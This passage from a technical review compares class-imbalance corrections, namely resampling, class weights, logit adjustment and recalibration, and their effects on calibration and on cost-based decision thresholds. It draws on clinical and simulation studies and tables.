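Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated 18 settings with six kinds of algorithm, including random forests and XGBoost. Models trained with corrections generally overstated risk. Recalibration didn't always fix their calibration, partly because it changed only the intercept, and some corrections had also made the predictions too extreme. But when 2% of cases had the event, every resampling method improved the ranking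 of support vector machines and random forests. After recalibration, a few of these combinations of resampling method and algorithm were slightly better than the uncorrected models in both ranking and calibration.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Resampling did not generally improve AUROC, and it raised the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) by a median of 0.029 to 0.080.

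One of the models was a feedforward neural network that predicted diabetes from 35 survey features. Balancing lowered its AUROC slightly, from 0.83 to between 0.80 and 0.82, and raised its Brier score from 0.098 to between 0.160 and 0.183. After undersampling, its calibration intercept was −1.83, close to the −1.82 predicted from the class shares, so the network behaved like logistic regression here. But none of these studies tested logit adjustment or class-balanced loss on a deep image classifier, so they don't show how large the harm is there.

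### Models that hardly absorb the correction

Oversampling barely affects some models. In Andersen and colleagues' data on low blood sugar in intensive care, it raised a random forest's Brier score only from 0.016 to 0.017, while undersampling raised the score to 0.118. Carriero and colleagues found that random forests often stayed well calibrated after oversampling, although not in their case study of real patients.

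Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared corrections for class imbalance on five datasets with two kinds of tree ensemble. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequency across bins of predictions. It was 0.052 without correction, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling.

A plausible reason is that tree ensembles can fit almost every training example, so weighting or repeating examples changes little, much as in a deep network after long training. Undersampling has a stronger effect because it removes examples.

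Liu applied the conversion formula to gradient-boosted trees trained with SMOTE, and the calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. On one dataset it more than doubled. Liu attributes this to SMOTE adding synthetic examples, which changes P(x | y) for the rare class as well as the class priors. The models may also have adjusted only partly to the new class proportions, in which case the full conversion overcorrects. A deep network trained with loss weights could have the same problem.

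Fitting a correction to held-out data avoids having to guess it. Liu used isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve from raw to calibrated probabilities, and it lowered the error from 0.090 to 0.026. In the full comparison, the recalibrated models were better calibrated than the untreated ones, but the comparison favours SMOTE because Liu didn't recalibrate the untreated models. Held-out recalibration also needs rare examples that could have gone into training.

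### Miscalibration after the best rebalancing

Lyu and colleagues found in simulations that a classifier was still miscalibrated when the margin ratio was the best possible for balanced error, and that the calibration error grew as the rare class got rarer. They proved the corresponding result for the mean squared error of the probabilities but checked it only numerically for the calibration error.

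Part of this is the prior shift again. Their test points have the same imbalance as the training data, while the rebalanced boundary treats the classes as equal. Their formulas also show a second part. On new points, the calibrated log-odds of the rare class are

2ρm · f(x) + log(π_r / π_c)

where f(x) is the classifier's logit, m is half the distance between the class centres, and ρ is the cosine between the learned direction and the ideal one. A correct probability therefore needs a rescaled logit as well as a shifted one.

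In the simulation with 4,000 dimensions and a 15% rare class, 2ρm is about 2.5. The table compares the classifier's predicted probabilities after the best rebalancing with the true frequencies among new points.

| Logit f(x) | Stated probability of "rare" | True frequency |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 73% | 69% |

Fitting a scale and a constant would correct the calibration errors in this table, but it can't restore the information that the classifier loses when ρ falls. As the rare class shrinks, the learned direction gets worse, and even perfectly calibrated probabilities become less useful for telling the classes apart.

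### Choosing a threshold from costs

The alternative to correcting the classifier is to keep calibrated probabilities and decide what to do with them afterwards. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, and let p be the probability that an input is rare. Treating it as rare costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm) on average, and treating it as common costs p × (cost of a miss). Treating it as rare is cheaper when

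p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Elkan's 2001 paper on cost-sensitive learning derives this threshold. It recommends training on the data as they are and making decisions from the estimated probabilities. Godau and colleagues give the rule for many classes, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost.

In the Gaussian example, with a false alarm costing 1, the total costs over 10,000 points are as follows.

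| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Cost with this threshold | Uncorrected classifier | Fully corrected classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 244 | 244 | 786 |
| 2 | 33% | 397 | 421 | 825 |
| 9 | 10% | 1,010 | 1,660 | 1,098 |
| 19 | 5% | 1,488 | 3,430 | 1,488 |

When the prior odds are 19 to 1, full correction is best only if a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. The two ratios are generally unrelated. For example, missing a disease doesn't become more harmful when the disease is rarer in the training data.

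A doctor who treats patients when their probability of disease exceeds 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. If the doctor mistakes fully corrected outputs for true probabilities and applies the same threshold to them, it corresponds to a true probability of about 0.6%, or 171 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one for patients at the threshold.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this kind of harm with net benefit, which is (TP − FP × t/(1 − t))/N, where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, t is the threshold and N is the number of patients. In the ovarian data, the balanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% or more, so treating nobody would have been better than following them.

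A threshold tuned by trial and error transfers less well than one derived from error costs. Godau and colleagues found that thresholds tuned on development data did not carry over to a different class mix. Recalibrating to the new mix and then applying the cost-based rule, with all errors weighted equally, lowered expected cost by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration.

### The best case for each side

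Correction is best justified when the output is a label and every class matters equally. Someone testing whether a network can recognise 8,142 species has no reason to favour the common ones and does not need to estimate how serious each kind of error is. Correction is equally well justified when the classes are equally common where the classifier is used, because the corrected probabilities are then the right ones.

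Another argument for correcting during training is that converting ordinary probabilities into balanced ones afterwards magnifies their errors. If the rare class makes up 5% of the data, an estimate one percentage point below a true probability of 5% becomes almost six points too low after conversion. Xia and Klusowski bound the average magnification at a factor of about 14 when the rare share is 5%, and 70 when it is 1%. These are worst cases, and the typical loss may be much smaller. The paper presents the choice as a trade between the simplicity of converting afterwards and the accuracy of rebalancing.

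Critics of these corrections have their strongest case when decisions depend on predicted probabilities. Patients and hospitals weigh errors differently, so no single corrected boundary suits them all, but one calibrated model can be used with any threshold. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues add that correcting and then recalibrating is worthwhile only if the correction improves discrimination. It rarely does so in clinical models with at most a few dozen predictors.

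Deep networks with thousands of features and few images of rare classes may be different, because the loss also affects which features they learn. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, though, changing the loss gained little over a post hoc correction. The post hoc correction also avoids much of the conflict, because it leaves the trained network unchanged. The network's original probabilities, recalibrated if necessary, can be used for decisions about risk, and its adjusted scores for assigning labels.
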